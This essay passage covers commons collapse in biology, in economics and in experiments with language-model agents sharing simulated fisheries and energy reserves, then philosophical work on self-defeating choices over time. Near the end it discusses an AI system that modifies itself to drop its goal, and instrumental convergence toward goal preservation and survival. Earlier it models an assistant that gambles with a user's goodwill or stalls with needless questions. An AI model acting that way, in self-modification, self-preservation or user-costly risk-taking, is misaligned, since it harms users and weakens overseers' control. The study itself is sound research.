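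The partner in this example never retaliates, so the player holds back only because it needs the partner alive. This restraint weakens as being alone becomes safer. With a loner's chance of 0.8, the player does best to defect 6 times. Above about 0.951, it does best to defect from the start. At 0.98, always defecting gives a 43 percent chance of surviving 50 rounds, compared with 28 percent for always cooperating. A good substitute for the partner thus removes the reason to protect the partner, much as a good investment elsewhere removes the reason to protect whales.

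### What limits the damage

A parasite similarly depends on its host. Its virulence is how much it raises the host's risk of death. Higher virulence often goes with faster transmission, but a dead host usually transmits nothing. The parasite's success therefore depends on the transmission rate multiplied by how long the infection lasts.

Suppose hosts die of other causes at a rate of 1 percent a day, and transmission rises with virulence but levels off. A parasite that adds 0.5 percentage points to the daily death rate might infect 0.1 new hosts a day for 67 days, or 6.7 in all. One that adds 2 points might infect 0.3 a day for 33 days, or 10 in all. One that adds 10 points might infect 0.64 a day, but for only 9 days, or 5.8 in all. Selection favours the middle parasite, even though it triples its host's death rate.

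When transmission has this shape, the best virulence is √(*K*μ), where μ is the death rate from other causes and *K* is the virulence at which transmission reaches half its maximum. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* uses a formula of the same form for a single parasite. When several parasites infect the same host, they share it as a resource, and a parasite that spares the host may only leave more for a rival. In some of that paper's simulations, one or more of the parasites evolved to extinction.

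Spatial structure can limit the damage by keeping a strategy's effects near those who use it. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) found in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* that a strain lacking a short-range signal could cheat only if the starting mixture contained enough normal cells. But Lin and Weitz found that putting players on a grid could either help or hurt. It made collapse easier to avoid when cooperation in a depleted environment was beneficial only among cooperators, and harder to avoid when it was beneficial only among defectors.

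Dividing a population into small groups can separate cooperators from cheaters by chance. If a tenth of the cells are cheaters and five cells start a new group, the group has a 59 percent chance of containing no cheaters. With a hundred founders, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. AZoLifeSciences' *Cooperation's Fate* (2026) describes a long-term *Myxococcus* experiment that compared populations with few and many survivors in each cycle. Its first author, Jyotsna Kalathera, presents the approach as a possible way to purge cheaters.

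Competition between species can also eliminate selfish species that would have survived alone. In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues model a species whose members fight each other over resources. In their example, selection within the species raises the effort spent on fighting to about 9 percent. This would make the species only about 9 percent less numerous if it lived alone, but it dies out when it competes with a similar species that does not fight. In a larger simulation, extinctions of isolated species roughly halved the typical incentive to be selfish among the survivors, and competition between species halved it again.

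The species that survive this process are those that already had less to gain from fighting, and no species becomes more restrained because of it. The process also requires enough separate species for some to fail while others survive.

### Firms, states and machines

If firms copy whichever rival earned the most this year, a practice that ruins their common supplier can spread through an industry without any manager intending it. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) suggests that human farming, city building and technological warfare could plausibly lead to ecological suicide. The bacterial experiments make the general mechanism credible, but they can't show how likely that outcome is for humans.

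Unlike bacteria, managers can abandon a practice before it ruins the firm, and they can agree on rules that also bind their rivals. Such rules may still take effect too late or be too weak. Sarkar (2023), in *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, modelled a fishery with inspections and punishment and still found cycles of depletion.

Developers who keep whichever version of a program scores best on a short test are also selecting on present success. Unlike natural selection, they could test a version for later damage before releasing it. But they can copy a program exactly and install it almost everywhere within days, so a hidden fault may reach every user before it shows up anywhere. States that all depend on one atmosphere or one financial system face a similar problem, because no separate population can take over if what they share fails.

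Long survival is therefore weaker evidence of prudence than it seems. A firm that has lasted a century may have looked after its suppliers, or it may have exploited them and be one of the few firms whose suppliers happened to withstand it. We can't tell which from the firm's record until the pressure on its suppliers exceeds what they have already withstood.

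## Do AI agents look after a resource they depend on?

Researchers can put the same AI agents on the same simulated lake hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the northern cod fishery with a different fleet. The first such agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and gradually learns to repeat the actions that earned them. In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues studied agents of this kind in a shared-resource game. They recorded several results for each game, as Piatti and colleagues later did, because no single score covers everything that happens to a group and its resource.

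A reinforcement learner can ruin a resource, such as a lake, many times while it learns what works. A language model has to manage the resource from a written description, as a person would, but it can discuss the problem with others.

### The 2024 tests

In GovSim, a game built by Piatti and colleagues, five copies of one language model fish in a shared lake. The fish stock doubles each month but collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The agents choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. Two other versions, about a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each version five times with each model.

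GPT-4o did best. Its groups kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent), compared with 7 for Claude 3 Opus and 6 for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison failed in every run. With several of these, each agent's catch averaged exactly 20 tons, which means the five agents emptied the lake in the first month.

A collapse in the first month could come from a failure to understand the lake or from distrust among its users. Even patient users do best to strip a lake if they expect the others to strip it.

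Piatti and colleagues tested the models' skills separately, which helps to tell the two explanations apart. When a model chose a catch without any group interaction, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test kept their groups going longer, and the scores accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. This suggests that the problem is poor forecasting. However, a stronger model probably does better at most things, so the correlation can't show that forecasting alone explains the longer survival.

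Cooperation was also fragile. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm, then added a fifth that had not seen those months and was told to maximise its own profit regardless of the effect on the others. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5, which could easily be due to chance, but the average catch per agent also fell, from 66 tons to 35. In one run that went well, the newcomer caught a lot in its first month, then cut back after talking with the others.

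Talking helped, as it did in the experiments with people. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22 percent.

The researchers also tried a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent caught 29 more tons. But the sentence gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them could not calculate themselves, so the improvement is weak evidence that moral reasoning made them more careful.

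### Writing binding rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the result. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

In an ample fishery, which can yield 50 units a round when the agents need 35, nobody starved over 12 rounds in 52.5 percent of runs without binding rules and 75 percent of runs with them. If the rules made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time in a single test. Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 percent, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

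Rehm's 52.5 percent and GPT-4o's 53.3 percent from 2024 measure different things, so they don't show whether models have improved. The 2024 figure counts any run in which the resource lasted, even if the agents caught very little. The nearest equivalent in Rehm's study is the share of runs in which the fishery lasted and at least one agent was still active, which was 72.5 percent without binding rules. Even that comparison is rough, because agents that starve stop fishing, which leaves more fish in the lake, and because the 2024 average includes the pasture and the river, which were harder. Five of Rehm's eight models were also small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano.

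The benefit of binding rules almost disappeared when fish were scarce. In the harshest fishery, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can yield only 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. No group without binding rules avoided starvation, and only one group in 40 with them did. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member, which would have reduced demand to what the lake could yield, but the others rejected these laws. Rehm's measure doesn't count expulsion by vote as a failure.

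Two changes each raised the success rate to 11 runs in 40. With extended reasoning, every success came through expelling members. With a starting treasury of 100 units, most successes came through sharing, and ten of the successful groups kept all five members. The treasury could have covered the shrunken lake's shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game, but most groups that had it still failed to conserve the fish and share out the reserve.

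### When restraint costs something now

In the ample fishery, agents could both meet their needs and conserve the stock. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point where those aims begin to conflict. Four copies of one model each need 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a night and have 7.25 left over from the day. Together they are 11 short, and they can draw the difference from a shared reserve. Like the fish in Clark's model, the reserve regrows fastest when half full. The agents can't communicate, see what the others took or know when the game will end. Each agent is told to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts, and warned that heavy use can reduce what the reserve provides later.

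The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refills. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy when it could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more a round, but ran it down when it could replace only 10. At 9.17, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average somewhere between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. They needed more than nine-tenths of their backup electricity in the second half of the game.

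The agents could have prevented this by giving up a little electricity. At the slowest regrowth rate, the group had to give up 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, which meant each agent going without less than 5 percent of its nightly demand. Leaving aside wear on the reserve, that adds up to 44 kilowatt-hours over 24 rounds. If each agent had instead drawn its full 11 kilowatt-hours every night, the reserve would have run out in round 10 and the group would have been 162 kilowatt-hours short by the end. The real groups did better than that, but they still lost the reserve.

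Rivalry alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish agents in the same game would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 but drain it with one of 0.90. The language models' results fell between those for 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers don't claim that the models have such a discount factor internally, since planning poorly, misreading how the reserve regrows or failing to coordinate could all produce the same decline. The selfish agents also had to follow one fixed policy throughout, so the comparison leaves out cleverer ways of exploiting the others.

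### Kings and peasants

An agent with more power than the rest has more to lose from a collapse and is more able to prevent one. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested whether that makes it careful. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and what they leave doubles each round, up to 120 dollars. In the unequal versions, three agents choose first and the fourth sees what they took. The fourth is either a "boss", who can take at most 30 dollars like the others, or a "king", who can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

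| Version | GPT-4o, runs lasting 12 rounds | GPT-5 | All six models in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 14 of 30 |
| King | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 30 |
| King who announces the stock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 30 |

The results for equals look far better than GovSim's, but the game is easier. Each agent earns a point for every 3 dollars it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar that anyone leaves in the pool. Taking 3 dollars therefore nets an agent only a quarter of a point that round. GovSim has no such reward for leaving fish in the water.

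The kings played by GPT-4o mini and o4-mini took 90 percent or more of what the others left, and their games ended almost immediately. This was a mistake even for a king whose only goal is its own score. Suppose the other three players take 15 dollars each. Taking the remaining 75 earns the king 25 points but ends the game, while taking 15 earns it 20 points that it can earn again every round, so it is ahead after two rounds.

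In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round, then took a large share. A patient owner who knew when the lake would stop mattering would do the same. But the stronger model was not always more careful. GPT-5's groups collapsed under a king after about four rounds, while GPT-4o's lasted.

### One agent and no rivals

AI agents can mismanage a resource even when they have no rivals for it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each a resource of its own for 100 steps, with ten trials per model. Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn, even when the stock was full. Under the game's rules, it could have taken 5 every step without lowering the stock.

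Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tested whether the models could hold quantities near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well for tens of steps and then drove one of them far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both near the target for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second whether or not it needed more, and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another trial, it added larger and larger amounts and finished nearly 11,000 units above the target.

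Lack of memory can't explain this, because each prompt contained the full history and was well under the model's length limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the numbers. They describe kinds of failure but don't report how often failures happened overall. Both models were also small and are now old.

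### Agents that can run out

An agent may depend on a budget and have to stop working when it runs out. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked out how this changes an ideal optimiser's choices. In their example, an AI assistant depends on a user's goodwill, which is at 10 points. If it reaches zero, the user ends the conversation.

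The assistant has three options. Asking for more detail always earns 1 point. A moderate answer earns 10 points 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer earns 10 points 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer has the best average, at 7 points against 4.5 for the detailed one. But the assistant has only 10 points to lose. If this is its last answer, that limit raises its own average to 8 points for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed answer and risks a loss that falls mostly on the user.

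The same budget can make the assistant too cautious. Suppose that if the conversation continues, the later rounds are worth *V* points, whichever option the assistant chooses now. Asking for detail then scores higher than giving the detailed answer when 1 + *V* is more than 9 + 0.95*V*, so when *V* is above 160. An assistant with enough rounds ahead would therefore ask another question when an answer would serve the user better.

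Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, the agent picks the option with the best average. When the budget is near zero, how the agent treats the user's goodwill depends on how much time it has left, as with the fisher and the last fish. The proof concerns agents that optimise perfectly, so language models may not behave this way.

### Forecasting, rivalry or the prompt?

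Changing only the prompt can make a shared resource last much longer. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without any discussion between agents, using Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized model, with its extended reasoning switched off. They varied only the instructions on how to think before choosing a catch. On average, the resource lasted 16.4 percent of the 12 rounds with the worst instructions and 85.2 percent with the best. These figures measure how long the resource lasted, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3 percent either.

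The first-round catches show two different mistakes. When told simply to reason and act, some agents took half the pool, which would be the right catch for one agent fishing alone but is disastrous when five are fishing. They had worked out how the resource regrows but hadn't accounted for the other agents. When told to predict what the others would do, some agents expected heavy fishing and took a large catch before the rest could. Better forecasting of the resource would help with the first mistake but not the second, which came from mutual distrust.

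The best instructions told agents to check whether they were using something others also needed and, if so, to divide it into shares. Like the sentence about what happens if everyone takes too much, these instructions gave the agents part of the solution. The results therefore show that the model could carry out a sustainable plan, but not that it would have come up with one unaided.

Less informative wording can also affect the outcome. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to GovSim prompts about how the agents regard, trust or influence one another. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation, groups of three did clearly better when the prompt described every relation as positive than when it described them all as negative. The statements contain no arithmetic, so they presumably worked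 by changing what the agents expected of each other. However, some models did better and others did worse with the positive wording than with prompts that said nothing about relations.

Rehm found a similar sensitivity in voting. When a preview named the agent that a law would expel immediately, voters passed the law 8 percent of the time. They passed it 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis.

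Poor forecasting is the best-supported explanation for the weakest models' failures, since they chose badly even without a group. Rivalry adds to the damage when agents can't talk or when their instructions lead them to expect the worst. The prompt seems to affect which of these mistakes a model makes, more than it acts as a third cause. More reasoning does not reliably help. In the energy game, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full mark from 46 percent to 10 percent, but had no clear effect on the other two models.

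A cleaner test would have one model play three full games, first with the whole lake to itself, then alongside four programs that always take a sustainable share, and then alongside copies of itself. If the model conserves in the first two games but not in the third, the problem is a lack of trust between the copies. All of these studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026, but GPT-5's record as king is a reason not to assume that stronger models will conserve better.

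### What a 12-round game can show

A short game can show that a model destroys a resource quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can look after one. Several models among Borah's equals completed five runs of 12 rounds without a collapse, or 60 safe rounds each. If the risk of collapse is the same and independent in every round, 60 safe rounds are still compatible with a risk of nearly 5 percent per round. At that rate, only about 1 game in 400 would last 120 rounds.

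Yuan and colleagues ran games of that length. With their best instructions, the agents kept the fishery going until they stripped it at the known end of the game. On the river, half the runs had collapsed by round 28, and on the pasture, half had collapsed by round 12. The agents usually took almost exactly the sustainable amount. Then in a single round they divided the whole pool among themselves instead of half, and nothing was left to regrow. If the risk of collapse on the river is constant, it is about 2.4 percent a round, so 74 percent of groups would finish a 12-round game and 5 percent would finish a 120-round one.

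A known final round also makes agents harder to judge, because one that plans to strip the lake in round 12 behaves until then exactly like one that would look after it forever. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues hid which round was the last, which removes the reason to plan on stripping the lake then, but 24 rounds is still a short time to watch for rare mistakes.

Longer games would still leave out the slowest kinds of damage. GovSim's agents know the rules and can see the stock fall within a month of overfishing. A manager of the shallow lake could overload it with phosphorus for a century before the water visibly changed, and agents that pass every test in GovSim might do the same.

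## Can every step be reasonable and the whole course self-defeating?

When the agents on the simulated river divided up the whole pool, the record showed which round was the mistake. Philosophers have described a case in which no single choice seems to be the mistake. A person with full information, no rivals and no special impatience still ends up in agony, through a series of choices that each looked like a good bargain.

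### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagines someone who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try out any settings he likes, and then the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or moves up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never go back down.

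Moving from 0 to 1 earns him $10,000 for a change he can't feel. The same is true of every later move. If he accepts every offer, he reaches the top in a little over 19 years with $10 million, in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. He knows this from the start because of the weekly trials.

His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard decision theory rules this out because it requires anyone who prefers B to A and C to B to prefer C to A. According to Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), his preferences follow this rule only when the steps are large. The article also quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another".

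Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and then stop there. Suppose he chooses 150. When he gets there he will still prefer 151, so to stop he has to turn down something he wants more, all things considered, which is irrational according to many theories. He also cannot explain why he chose 150 rather than 151.

### Damage without rivals

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution and similar harms in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). Such damage often builds up from acts that each have a negligible effect. Andreou argues that one person, or a group that acts as one, can cause it by following informed preferences that run in a circle, so it doesn't require conflict between people. For example, everyone in a town that owns a river might agree each year that they prefer one more workshop to slightly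 clearer water. They would vote for every workshop, but after 50 years they would gladly trade them all for the river they used to have.

The lone fisher who takes 51 fish a round also does damage in small steps, but better counts of the fish would prevent it. The owner with a discount factor of 0.4 knowingly depletes the lake and gets the outcome they rank highest. The self-torturer foresees everything and still ends up with an outcome he ranks below his starting point.

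Elson (2026) argues in *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* that considering each climate measure in isolation is a mistake, as it is with each turn of the dial. An agreed limit on warming may be somewhat arbitrary, like a rule of sleeping eight hours a night, but people should keep to it even when a particular sacrifice seems to achieve almost nothing. Countries also have conflicting interests over climate, so the self-torturer can explain only part of their difficulty.

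### Does some step make the difference?

Many philosophers think the puzzle depends on treating a difference the man can't feel as no difference. If the pain at 1,000 outweighs $10 million, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one of the thousand steps must do more harm than its $10,000 payment is worth.

Suppose the harm he suffers at setting *n* is worth 20*n*² dollars to him.

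| Stops at | Money earned | Harm from pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.0 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10.0 million | $20.0 million | −$10.0 million |

He should take the step from 249 to 250, which does $9,980 of harm, and stop there, because the next step does $10,020 of harm. If he goes on to the top, he makes 750 mistakes in a row, the first of which costs him only $20.

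Comparing neighbouring settings is also a poor way to find out whether they feel different. Suppose he can't tell setting 30 from 0 but can tell 31 from 0. Then 30 and 31 feel different to him, though he would never discover it by switching between them.

A defender of the puzzle can accept that every step adds some pain but deny that the man can put an exact price on it. The table requires him to value pain in money precisely enough to tell $9,980 from $10,020. People rarely have preferences that precise, and his weekly trials would not give him such preferences.

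For some environmental damage, the objection succeeds without such precise preferences. The shallow lake has a tipping point, so one extra load of phosphorus does most of the harm. If nobody knows which of 1,000 equal loads that will be, the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping the lake. If losing the lake would cost 3,000 times what a load earns, the expected loss from the first load is three times its earnings, so by ordinary decision theory the farms should not add it. The puzzle remains for damage that builds up smoothly, when people's goals are too imprecise to set a value on each step.

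### What self-defeat proves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit found arguments of the following kind weaker than they seem: if the self-torturer does nothing wrong at any step and still ruins his life, then any theory that approves each step is false.

Parfit's main target was the self-interest theory, the view that each person should aim to make their own life go as well as possible. It can be self-defeating for an individual, because someone who always tries to do what is best for themselves may do worse than someone who doesn't. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion. If she cared only about her own happiness, she would find the work dull and be less happy overall. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory, because it tells Kate to aim for a life that goes well, and she best achieves that by keeping her passion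 for her books.

The theory can also be self-defeating for a group. If all five fishers on a shared lake follow it successfully, each ends up with less than if none of them had. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory either, because the theory is about what is rational for each person. Each fisher does better by overfishing than by holding back while the other four overfish. Parfit thinks the same result would be a serious fault in a moral theory, since people are meant to follow morality together.

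Parfit then considered one person at different times. Someone who always does what best serves their present aims can achieve the aims they have at each time less well than if they had acted differently. A supporter of the self-interest theory might take this as proof that rationality can't be only about present aims. Parfit called this a weak defence, because those who think it is only about present aims can answer, as before, that their theory covers what is rational at a time, not over a life. Anyone who accepts this answer for groups but not for lives has to explain why a person's different times belong together in a way that different people do not.

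### Actions that take time

Tenenbaum's extended theory of rationality offers one explanation. It starts from actions, which take time, rather than from choices made at an instant. Its basic principle, that people must pursue sufficient means to their ends, connects making batter with making a cake. It follows that people should not pursue ends they can't achieve together. Whether someone who wrote a book between 2010 and 2020 did so rationally depends on what they did throughout the decade, because the action of writing the book connects those times.

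The theory also allows ends to be partly indeterminate. A baker may not have decided how good the cake has to be or exactly when it should be ready. Suppose she would also like to listen to the radio. *Rational Powers in Action III* adds that her mixer drowns it out. One more moment of listening makes no difference to the cake, so at every moment she prefers to keep listening. If she always acts on that preference, she will never make the cake.

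Standard decision theory implies that there is a best moment to stop. Tenenbaum argues that the listener's ends don't pick one out. At many moments she has clearly heard enough and clearly still has time to bake, and stopping at any of them is rational. She therefore has permission, at any moment, to turn down what she prefers for the sake of the cake. She must use some of these permissions, though no particular one. If she never does, she is irrational over the afternoon as a whole, though not at any moment in it.

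The same reasoning applies to a supplier. Suppose a furniture maker buys timber from one sawmill at $100 a load and wants both to save money and to keep a mill that does good work. Each month he can cut the price by half a percent, and no single cut that small would ruin the mill. The mill clearly does good work at $80 or more and clearly can't at $60 or less, and its work gets gradually worse in between. After 44 cuts the price is $80.21, and after 102 it is $59.97, which is too low for good work.

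He acts rationally if he stops at the 12th cut or the 44th, but if he makes all 102, he ruins something he meant to keep, even though no single cut ruins it. On Tenenbaum's theory, he doesn't have to refuse any particular cut, but he does have to stop before the cuts ruin it.

The verdict would change if the furniture maker cared only about money. Tenenbaum accepts that wealth can be ranked very finely and that decision theory works well for such ends. The furniture maker would then have an exact best price, even if he couldn't calculate it. So the extended theory adds little to what economists already conclude about a fleet that wants only profit. It adds more for people who also want what they depend on to stay in good condition but have only a rough idea of what that means.

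Tenenbaum's main argument against an exact stopping point uses a one-off version of the self-torturer. Suppose someone's back pain is already as bad as setting 250, and a cosmetics trial offers her $10,000 to accept pain equal to 251. She should refuse according to the arithmetic in the table, because the offer is $20 too low. In Tenenbaum's version, the offer is $100,000 and she is looking forward to a new kitchen. It seems absurd to call her irrational for accepting. The extended theory permits her to accept, because taking one such offer doesn't threaten her goal of living without much pain, although taking a long series of them does.

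This argument depends on an intuition about a difference too small to feel, and critics of the puzzle distrust that kind of intuition. If the extra pain lasts for life, the offer may be slightly too low to make up for it.

One might also object that the theory doesn't tell the baker when to stop. Tenenbaum thinks this takes a skill, which he calls practical judgment, and that people who lack it procrastinate even if they don't discount the future. Most of us need policies to help. A novelist might resolve to write 2,000 words a week, and the furniture maker never to pay less than $85. Strict policies are easier to follow but make people inflexible, like the writer who can't take an hour off on the first sunny day of March. Catch quotas and climate targets work the same way. The exact level may be arbitrary, but without one people can always put off restraint until next year.

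### Judging one moment at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) takes the opposite view, that every requirement of rationality applies to a person at a single time. What someone ought to think or do now depends on their present state of mind, and they should treat their past and future selves' opinions much as they would treat other people's. This view is appealing partly because it avoids hard questions about personal identity. If a machine made two copies of someone, we could say what each copy ought to believe without first deciding whether either was the original person.

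On this view, once we have assessed each moment of the self-torturer's 19 years, there is nothing further to assess about the years as a whole. Each week he can decide only about that week's turn of the dial, much as each fisher can decide only about their own catch. Hedden accepts that people can follow a sequence of choices they would have rejected as a whole, but he denies that this alone makes them irrational. He thus accepts Parfit's parallel between times and people.

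He can still find fault with the self-torturer, who already has all his circular preferences in the first week. Standard decision theory counts those preferences as incoherent. The self-torturer may also have two conflicting attitudes, intending to avoid agony while expecting to accept every offer.

The baker is a harder case. At a quarter past three she intends to bake and expects to stop listening in time, which is coherent. By five she has been wrong about this for almost two hours, and someone who thinks rational requirements apply only at single moments can say that she is now irrational to keep trusting herself. But the moment when she should have stopped trusting herself seems as hard to find as the last safe moment to start the cake.

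Abelard Podgorski challenged Hedden in 2016 by pointing out that we criticise how people think over time as well as what they think at an instant. Suppose a judge weighs the evidence in a case, nearly reaches a verdict, then starts over, and does this all week. The judge's opinions might fit the evidence at every instant, but something is wrong with how the judge reasoned over the week.

Hedden replied that Podgorski's cases were unconvincing, but that the general challenge might justify requirements on processes such as reasoning. He would treat these requirements as derivative, so that a way of reasoning is irrational only insofar as it tends to make people worse at meeting the requirements that hold at a single time.

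This reply may be enough for belief, the main subject of their exchange, but it is less clear that it works for action. To condemn the baker's habit of listening for one more minute, Hedden would need a requirement that applies at a single moment and that the habit leads her to break. Tenenbaum argues that she needn't break any, so Hedden's reply covers the baker only if his opponents are wrong on this point.

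### What plans add

Michael Bratman's planning theory lies between these two positions. *Rational Powers in Action II* groups him with philosophers who still judge a person's rationality at a particular time but let that person's earlier attitudes affect the verdict.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday has settled whether to go. They now have to choose a flight, and they can't also plan to have dinner at home that night. People's plans should be consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and people should work out how to carry them out in good time. Plans should also be fairly stable, because nobody has time to keep reconsidering every decision.

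If the self-torturer plans in the first week to stop at 150, going past 150 means abandoning a plan, whereas going past 149 did not. Turning the dial to 151 is then a mistake made at an identifiable point. But he foresaw that he would prefer 151, and he still does, so Bratman has to explain why an old plan should outweigh a present preference. Bratman can't answer that intending something always creates a reason to do it, because then the self-torturer could give himself a reason to go to 1,000 just by planning to. Bratman himself discussed this difficulty.

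Luca Ferrero's *What Good Is a Diachronic Will?* (2009) argues that the ability to settle one's future conduct is valuable mainly because it makes unified activities possible, ones whose parts belong together instead of just following one another. He has also described decisions as dividing the work of deliberation between earlier and later selves. The later self normally has reason to defer to the earlier one, who has already thought the matter through. This gives the self-torturer a better reason to stop at 150 than mere consistency does, because in the first week he asked how far he should go altogether, while at 150 he is asking only about the next step. However, he can ask the larger question again in any week, and he might then choose 160.

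Neither account covers a man who never made a plan, and the furniture maker might accept each month's saving without ever having thought about where to stop. *Reconsidering Intentions* (2016), also by Tenenbaum, argues that special rules for when to reconsider a plan are either superfluous or invalid. If the baker leaves halfway through to help a friend move house, she has failed to do what baking her cake required, and we need not add that she has broken a plan. The furniture maker fails in the same way, since he was trying to keep a good sawmill whether or not he had planned how.

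### Dropping the goal

All these views assume that the person keeps their goal, but someone can also escape failure by giving it up. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) use this possibility in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* to argue against part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Lists of these means usually include preserving one's current goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about.

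Suppose an AI system has the goal of keeping a lake stocked for 20 years. On Monday it modifies itself to remove this goal, and from Tuesday it lets the stock run out. According to Southan and colleagues, the system never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. On Monday it has the goal but hasn't yet failed, and by Tuesday it no longer has the goal. They claim only that dropping a goal doesn't in itself make an agent irrational about means. They don't predict that AI systems will behave like this, or deny that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it.

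A common reading of the means-end requirement gives them some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone who has an end but doesn't intend what they believe is a necessary means can satisfy this version of the requirement by intending the means, giving up the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Critics object that these don't seem equally rational, and giving up the belief seems especially bad. But on this reading, giving up the end restores coherence.

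The most direct reply is that the system is already irrational on Monday. It can keep the lake stocked only if it keeps the goal of doing so. That goal is therefore one of the means it needs, and it discards this means while it still has the goal. Similarly, someone who throws away a key on Monday that they will need on Tuesday is irrational on Monday, before anything has gone wrong. Southan and colleagues think a goal is different from a key, because the person without the key still wants to open the door on Tuesday, whereas the system no longer has the goal of keeping the lake stocked. Their critics answer that the mistake is discarding a necessary means, whatever the agent wants afterwards.

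Decision theorists can make the reply more precise. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard argument that an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function will never choose an action it foresees would change that function. Suppose the lake has a 90 percent chance of staying stocked if the system keeps its goal and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Judged by the goal the system has on Monday, dropping that goal is worse because it lowers the chance of a stocked lake by 80 percentage points. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow similarly finds that decision theory gives agents a bias towards preserving their desires, even when those desires are picked at random.

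A bias is weaker than a requirement, and an agent with several goals may do better by dropping one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival can help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole.

Whether the replies succeed depends on what a goal is. If the system's goal is a preference about the state of the lake in 20 years, regardless of what the system wants by then, it acts against that preference when it drops the goal. If a goal is only something an agent is currently pursuing, it is harder to say what the system did wrong.

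Momentary theories have little trouble with this case, because they can count what the system did on Monday as irrational given its preferences that day. Bratman can also object if the system dropped a settled goal for no reason. The case is harder for Tenenbaum's theory, which was built to assess long stretches of time, because the theory allows people to give up their ends.

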